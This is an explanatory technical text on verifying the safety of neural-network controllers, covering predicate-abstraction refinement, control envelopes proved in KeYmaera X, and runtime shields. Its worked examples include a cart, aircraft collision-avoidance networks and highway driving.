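The combined query requires the same state to produce the action and determine where it leads. In the basic algorithm, one state can show that an action is possible while another determines where it leads. The cart example that failed with two cells needs only one with the combined query. The network moves right only from positions up to 0.01, so the cart ends at 0.51 at most. The combined query is harder to solve because the solver has to process the network and the plant together. This method also requires the plant's rule to be linear.

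Even with these queries, a path through several cells can be spurious, because the cart may enter a cell at one position and appear to leave it from another. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the refinement in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

To see how it works, measure the cart's position in whole hundredths, from −100 to 100, so that each move is 50. The network moves right up to position 1 and left from position 2, except at 91, where it wrongly moves right. The cart starts between 0 and 10. Begin with the whole track as one cell:

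1. The solver finds that the network moves right at 91, which takes the cart off the track. But no cart starting at 10 or less can leave the track in one move. The algorithm computes from where a move to the right would do so, and splits the cell at x > 50.
2. The next path has two moves to the right. The plant allows this, for example from 5 to 55 to 105, but at 5 the network moves left. The solver's evidence for the first move was position 1, where the network does move right. The algorithm separates the two positions by splitting at x > 1.
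3. Two moves to the right still seem possible from 1, by way of 51. At 51 the network moves left, and the solver's evidence for the second move was position 91. The algorithm splits at x < 91. It also works back one move to the right and splits at x < 41.

The track now has five cells, and the cart can't reach the one that contains 91. The network is therefore safe for these starting states, even though it has a fault. The first path was spurious because of the plant, and the other two because of the network's choices. Ordinary refinement handles only the first kind of spurious path well.

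Each split separates at least two states that were in the same cell. With finitely many states, the process therefore eventually ends in a proof or a real counterexample. For each path, the algorithm checks only one concrete run, so it doesn't need a formula containing a copy of the network for every step. If it checks the wrong run and overlooks a real failure, a later round will find it.

### What refinement has achieved

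The 2023 experiments covered 27 combinations of a network and a planning task, such as stacking blocks or solving a sliding puzzle. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 units. Within a 12-hour limit for each combination, the method proved 14 networks safe, found failures in six and was inconclusive for seven. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved no networks safe, although it found some failures faster.

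The proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours and used between 19 and 128 predicates. Vinzent and colleagues put the method's current limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions.

A natural improvement is to split only on the variables that influence the network's choice. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a solver to find those variables. This sometimes helped, but no version was best in every case.

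The latest extension, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), gives an algorithm that decides whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a chosen limit. Running it repeatedly with different limits yields upper and lower bounds on that probability. The paper reports non-trivial bounds in cases where encodings into leading probabilistic model checkers were ineffective. Finding the right cell to split is harder in the probabilistic setting because the counterexamples are more complicated than a single path.

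Predicate abstraction also works for controllers other than networks, which allows a direct comparison. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) trained tree ensembles, each adding up the outputs of 5 to 30 decision trees, to imitate neural controllers. They then verified both kinds of controller with this method, using a solver specialised for each.

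With one exception, the ensembles were faster to verify than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. Some proofs took seconds for the ensemble, while verification of the network timed out after 12 hours. On most tasks, the ensembles performed about as well as the networks and nearly always chose the same actions.

But an engineer can't use those proofs for the networks, as a robot-navigation task shows. One network could drive the robot into a wall, while the ensembles trained to imitate it were safe because they turned the robot in the last step instead of driving on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of the learning process. An engineer who had verified the ensembles in place of the network would have wrongly declared the network safe.

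### Size against precision

With k intervals per variable and n variables, a uniform grid has kⁿ cells. In the VerticalCAS experiment, Reluplex took about 0.02 seconds per query. A grid with ten intervals for each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables has a trillion cells, so at that rate even one query per cell would take about 600 processor-years.

Adaptive splitting reduces the number of cells, but the number can still be very large. If only the cells along the border between two actions need to be small, their number still grows roughly as kⁿ⁻¹. With 100 intervals for each of six variables, that is about ten billion cells instead of a trillion. Katz and colleagues needed only about 5% as many cells as a uniform grid in their final partition for the simplified collision problem. However, they describe the worst case as exponential in the number of inputs and do not expect their method to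 work for controllers that take images as input.

Polynomials can cover larger regions, but they also grow with the number of variables. A polynomial of total degree 3 in 12 variables has a manageable 455 coefficients, but a Bernstein polynomial that allows degree 3 in each variable separately has 4¹², or almost 17 million.

Larger cells don't always save time either. In their 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues added predicates gradually and found that verification was often fastest with an intermediate number. When there were few predicates, each query covered a large region in which many of the network's units were undecided, while adding many made the queries easier but produced too many cells.

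Engineers introduced collision-avoidance networks to replace a large lookup table, and the networks need about a thousandth of the storage. To verify them, Katz and colleagues had to build a surrogate that is itself a table, with millions of cells. This table does not have to fit on the aircraft, but it is too large for a person to read.

An engineer can use a fine surrogate for the proof and read a coarser version of it, because merging cells preserves containment.

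Bayani and Mitsch's system Fanoos (2020) lets a user ask when a controller behaves in a certain way, such as pushing hard to the left. Fanoos computes bounds on the network's outputs over boxes of inputs, then describes the boxes where the behaviour may occur, using terms that the engineers have defined. Because the bounds are sound, these boxes include every state with that behaviour, though perhaps also some without it. The user can then request a more abstract or more detailed answer. Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated Fanoos on a controller for a double pendulum and on a model that predicts processor usage.

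A sound description can still be too coarse to prove safety. The one-leaf tree for the cart reduces to "the controller never moves the cart by more than 0.6", and the safety proof required a tree with three leaves.

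## Starting from a verified set of safe actions

Engineers can also define a surrogate's action sets before looking at any network. They work out from the plant which actions are safe, prove that the plant stays safe under all of them, and then check that the network's output is always one of these actions. The transfer theorem still applies, but the sets now describe what any controller may do instead of what one network does.

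### A control envelope for the cart

A control envelope gives a set of allowed actions for each state. It is safe if the plant stays safe whichever of these actions the controller takes. For the cart, the most permissive safe envelope follows from the rule x' = x + u. A cart at x stays on the track exactly when

−1 − x ≤ u ≤ 1 − x

At x = 0.91, for example, u can be anything from −1.91 to 0.09. Every allowed action keeps the cart on the track, so the track is an inductive invariant.

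Containment can then be checked with an open-loop query that searches for a position on the track where the network's output breaks these limits. No such position exists for −0.5x or −1.2x, so both controllers are safe for all time. The network with the spike fails because it outputs 0.5 at x = 0.91. The controller u = −2.5x also fails because it outputs −2.5 at x = 1, where the lower limit is −2. The limits on u take the plant into account, so they catch this fault, which the query about the controller's direction missed.

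### From an envelope to a query about the network

Real machines move continuously between control actions, which makes their envelopes harder to prove safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a logic for programs that mix computation with physical motion. Its safety statements have the form

start → [(envelope; plant)*] safe

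The semicolon means "then", and the star means "repeat any number of times". The formula is true if every run from a starting state is in a safe state after each repetition. The number of repetitions has no limit, so a proof covers unlimited time. Engineers can build such proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a simple example. A car at a positive position p must never reach 0, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows every v with

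p + Tv > 0

With T = 0.5 and p = 10, v can be anything above −20. The car then can't reach 0 before the controller acts again, so p > 0 is an inductive invariant.

The method of Teuber and colleagues, VerSAILLE, connects such a proof to a network in three steps:

1. Engineers prove an envelope safe and find an inductive invariant for it, or take both from published work.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into an arithmetic formula that is true of a state and an action exactly when the proof covers that action in that state.
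3. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state where the network's action makes the formula false.

If no such state exists, the network is safe for unlimited time. In the example, the verifier searches for a position p > 0 where the network's velocity v gives p + Tv ≤ 0. The theorem holds for feedforward networks with most common activation functions.

Step 3 is difficult because the formulas for real machines are rarely linear, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curved constraint between straight pieces and pass the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier. This approximation can produce spurious counterexamples. But each counterexample lies in one of the network's linear pieces, where a solver can check the original curved constraint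 without encoding the whole network. With this check, the method finds a counterexample exactly when one exists.

### Collision-avoidance advisories

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance, with networks of six hidden layers of 45 units. These are larger than the VerticalCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer verified. The envelope came from earlier work by Jeannin and co-workers on ACAS X. The analysis covers encounters with an aircraft in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible near collision. As before, each previous advisory has its own network:

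| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
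| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses and advises a descent at that rate. A near collision occurs six seconds later, and a different advisory would have avoided it.

For the unsafe networks, the tool found the first counterexample in between 2 and 83 minutes and took hours to list every region that contains a violation. The number of regions doesn't measure how much of the state space is unsafe, because each region is one linear piece of the network and can be tiny.

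The two proofs don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is needed. They also don't extend to other aircraft that climb or descend, since a partial search of those cases found counterexamples for both networks. Because the system switches networks whenever its advisory changes, a proof for the whole system would require every network to pass.

The failures don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for level flight. They used different networks and followed encounters forward from their starting states. VerSAILLE checks every state in the invariant, so a network can fail in a state that its own advice would never lead to.

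The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only with the exact check on each region, because the approximation alone left spurious counterexamples. The tool grouped output conditions that share the same input region, so it needed only about 19,000 queries. A naive rewriting of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

These networks have 270 ReLU units, the most the tool had verified, and the tool's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units. Teuber and colleagues say, though, that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time. One of their own networks, which steered a simulated airship, performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

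### A car that must be able to stop

Prebet and colleagues studied a car on a single-lane highway, where a neural network chooses whether the car brakes, idles or accelerates. When another car is in front, their envelope allows an action if the controlled car could still stop in time afterwards, even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the controller acts at least once a second. Each car needs 40 metres to stop.

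- If the rear car brakes immediately, it stops in the same distance as the front car, so braking is safe at any gap.
- If it idles for a second first, it needs 60 metres, so the gap must be more than 20.
- If it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for a second, it travels 22.5 metres and then needs 62.5 more to stop from 25 metres per second. The gap must be more than 45.

KeYmaera X proofs show that the envelope prevents collisions for unlimited time. They hold for any speed limit, reaction time and braking power that satisfy simple constraints, so engineers can reuse them for a different car.

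The study also proves that a controller program refines the envelope, so every run of the program is also a run of the envelope. The program gives the three actions arbitrary scores, selects the action with the highest score, and continues only if the envelope allows it. This safety check is part of the program, so the refinement proof says nothing about a particular network. Its purpose is to restate the envelope in terms of a network's three scores. Whether a network satisfies the resulting formula is a separate query, and both of the networks that Prebet and colleagues trained failed it:

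| Network | Counterexample regions | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, front car brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Retrained | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

The crashes happened in simulations that started from states in the counterexample regions. Prebet and colleagues suggest that the original network rarely saw emergency braking during training, because the other cars in the simulator seldom brake hard.

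The retraining runs included frequent emergency braking, and 80% of them started inside the invariant. The retrained network then completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash, but the verifier still found thousands of regions with violations.

In a few of the crashes (221), the retrained network's car would have crashed in simulation even with full braking, which the envelope proof rules out. The simulator had computed the motion in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but the car still crashed under the network's control in almost all of these cases.

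The simulator's default controls didn't match the written specification either. "Brake" lowered a target speed instead of slowing the car, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond by accelerating to 15. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting before training their networks. Otherwise, even a successful proof would not have applied to the simulated car.

### What to do when the network leaves the envelope

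One option is to restrict the domain. The network with the spike is safe when the cart starts within 0.85 of the middle. To prove this with an envelope, the engineers need a stricter one that keeps the cart within 0.85, and the network satisfies it. Running the old query on fewer states isn't enough, because the original envelope allows a cart at 0.85 to move to 1, outside the smaller domain. The engineers also have to make sure that a real machine starts in the smaller domain.

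They can also use the counterexample regions to guide retraining of the network, then run the query again. But the new network may fail too, as the highway study shows.

The last option is to override the network at run time. A monitor or shield checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that the envelope forbids. Prebet and colleagues tested two versions on their original network. One replaces a forbidden action with a fixed fallback, here braking. The other takes the allowed action that the network scores highest. In 1,000 simulated runs behind a car that braked hard, the simulated vehicle crashed in 99.6% of runs with the network alone and in none with either version. Performance also improved, with the average reward rising from 5.4 to 16.5.

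Every state in the invariant must have at least one allowed action, or the shield may have no action to substitute for the network's.

### A verified program as a shield

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by running a small verified program beside the network. Their algorithm first searches for a simple formula that imitates the network in simulation, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, it found

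action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

The algorithm then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, is at most zero in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next under the program. The states where E is at most zero form an inductive invariant. If the algorithm can't find such a polynomial for all the starting states, it shrinks the starting region until it finds one, then finds another formula for the remaining states. The final program switches between formulas depending on the state.

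During operation, the shield does the following at each step:

1. It predicts the next state under the network's action.
2. If that state is in the invariant, the machine takes the network's action.
3. Otherwise, the machine takes the program's action, which the proof guarantees will keep it in the invariant.

For the cart, the program could be −0.5x and the invariant could be the whole track. At 0.91, the network with the spike outputs 0.5, which would move the cart to 1.41. The shield uses −0.455 instead, and the cart moves to 0.455. The network can control it from there without another intervention.

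Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the shield prevented every failure:

| Task | Network's failures without shield | Interventions with shield | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart with pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
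| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

Even on the oscillator, the shield intervened in under 2% of the steps (93,703 of five million). About a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary because the network's action would have been safe. With the eight-car platoon, the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield intervened several times in a row.

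The network remains useful because the machine settles into its target state faster with the shielded network than with the program alone. The cart with a pole took 681 steps on average instead of 1,913. The network also helped find the program. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's action to between −1 and 1, they could not train a safe linear controller directly, but they quickly found one by imitating the network.

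A more permissive invariant reduces interventions but can be slower to evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by 4% but increased the extra running time from 7% to 27%.

The guarantee covers the network and shield together. The program's safety proof "does not automatically lift" to the network, as Zhu and colleagues point out. How closely the program imitates the network can affect how often the shield intervenes, but not safety. The guarantee no longer applies if someone removes the shield or reuses the network elsewhere, even if the shield never intervened in testing.

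The guarantee also depends on how accurate the shield's predictions are. Zhu and colleagues compute the next state with a simple approximation, in steps of 0.01 seconds, and assume that disturbances stay within known limits. If the real machine moves differently than predicted, the shield may approve an action that takes the machine out of the invariant.

### A tree that only gives advice

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also combine a learned model with a separate proof of correctness. They extract a decision tree from the network and use the tree to guide an algorithm that constructs a new controller, which doesn't contain the network.

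The algorithm treats the problem as a game. In each round, one player reveals which part of the state space the plant is in, and this determines the tree's suggested action. The other player, the controller, chooses an action and earns a point if it follows the suggestion. The algorithm looks for a strategy that guarantees the most points among those that satisfy the specification whatever the first player does.

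The game includes every possible run of the plant, so the resulting controller is correct even if all the tree's advice is bad. An inaccurate tree can only reduce performance here, whereas it can hide faults in the search for bad runs. The strategy's guaranteed score is a lower bound on how often the controller agrees with the tree in any run.

They tested this on the taxi, requiring it to reach a gas station at least every 30 steps. The network, which had not been trained for this requirement, collected 159 passengers on average in 1,000 steps. A decision tree extracted from it collected 147, and the controller that used the tree as adviser while visiting the gas station collected 122. With a small forest of trees as adviser, the new controller collected only 96, although the forest alone collected 154, more than the single tree. Imitating the network well therefore didn't ensure that a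 surrogate would be a good adviser.

In another test, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added a wall that was absent in training. The new controller got past it, while a shielded network got stuck because it kept selecting the blocked move. They go too far in calling this task impossible for shields on the grounds that a shield can only substitute an arbitrary action, since it can also use the network's next-best action or a verified program. But neither of these plans a way around a wall, so the new controller may well have a practical advantage.

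The new controller also suits small chips, because it doesn't have to run the network at every step. However, the user has to supply a simplified version of the state space in which the game can be solved.

### Can people read the allowed actions?

A small model of the allowed actions could help people understand a shielded system, because shields are often very large tables that list the allowed actions for each state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) converts these tables into a hierarchy of decision trees.

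The top tree sorts states into four categories:

- safe: every action is allowed
- critical: only some actions are allowed
- dangerous: every action carries too much risk, but nothing has gone wrong yet
- unsafe: the system has already violated the safety property.

For critical and dangerous states, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows. In one example, a state is critical if an obstacle is 3 to 10 metres ahead, and the second tree shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. If someone asks why an action is forbidden, the system can also display the sequences of events that could follow it.

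Here are the sizes for highway driving and for an aircraft that has to follow the centreline of a taxiway. Tree sizes are numbers of nodes, and those for the second tree are averages:

| Task | Table entries | Single tree | Top tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
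| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. The hierarchy helps mainly in the two tasks with variable speed, where a reader follows one top tree and one second tree instead of a single tree with 113 or 555 nodes. Average sizes can hide large trees, such as an 81-node second tree in the task with two lanes and variable speed.

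The top tree is small even though it reproduces the shield's categories exactly. Its size depends partly on tests that the user provides, such as one on the distance that would remain after accelerating. Rieder and colleagues report that a suitable extra test would make the largest top tree much smaller, but that finding one takes detailed knowledge of the task.

There is no evidence yet that these trees help people. Tree size is the paper's only measure of explainability, and Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work. They also observed a few crashes while training with the shield on the three-lane highway with variable speed. Their traffic model was not fully accurate, so even a tree that represents the shield perfectly can give readers a false sense of safety.

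### Weighing the two directions

These trees are far smaller than the millions of cells that Katz and colleagues needed to describe a collision-avoidance network. The tasks differ, but an envelope is also simpler to describe, because it depends on the plant and the safety property and doesn't have to follow the irregular borders between a network's choices. Engineers can therefore prove it once and reuse it for every network that controls the same plant.

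However, a successful check may reveal little about how the network behaves. The controller u = −2x moves the cart from x to −x at every step, so a cart that starts at 1 jumps between the two ends of the track forever. Both this controller and −0.5x satisfy the cart's envelope. Similarly, the trees of Rieder and colleagues show that every action is allowed in a safe state, but not which one the network will take. With the three-leaf tree, whose action sets closely follow −0.5x, one can also prove that the cart comes within 0.5 of the middle in at most four steps. Proofs about reaching a goal or using little energy usually need action sets this close to the network's own choices.

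A safe network can also fail the check. Suppose the engineers prove an envelope that only allows pushes towards the middle. The network u = −0.5x + 0.05 is safe, but it breaks this rule at x = 0.05, where it pushes the cart slightly outward. The engineers then have to find and prove a more permissive envelope, which may take a specialist in control theory, whereas with sets computed from the network they can respond to a spurious counterexample by splitting cells.

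For a safety property of a plant with known equations, an envelope is probably the better starting point, particularly if engineers expect to retrain the network or can add a shield. Without a shield, they still have to verify the network on the whole invariant, which took up to 21 minutes for the two collision-avoidance networks that passed. If the envelope is hard to find, or they want to know what the network will actually do, they need sets computed from the network.
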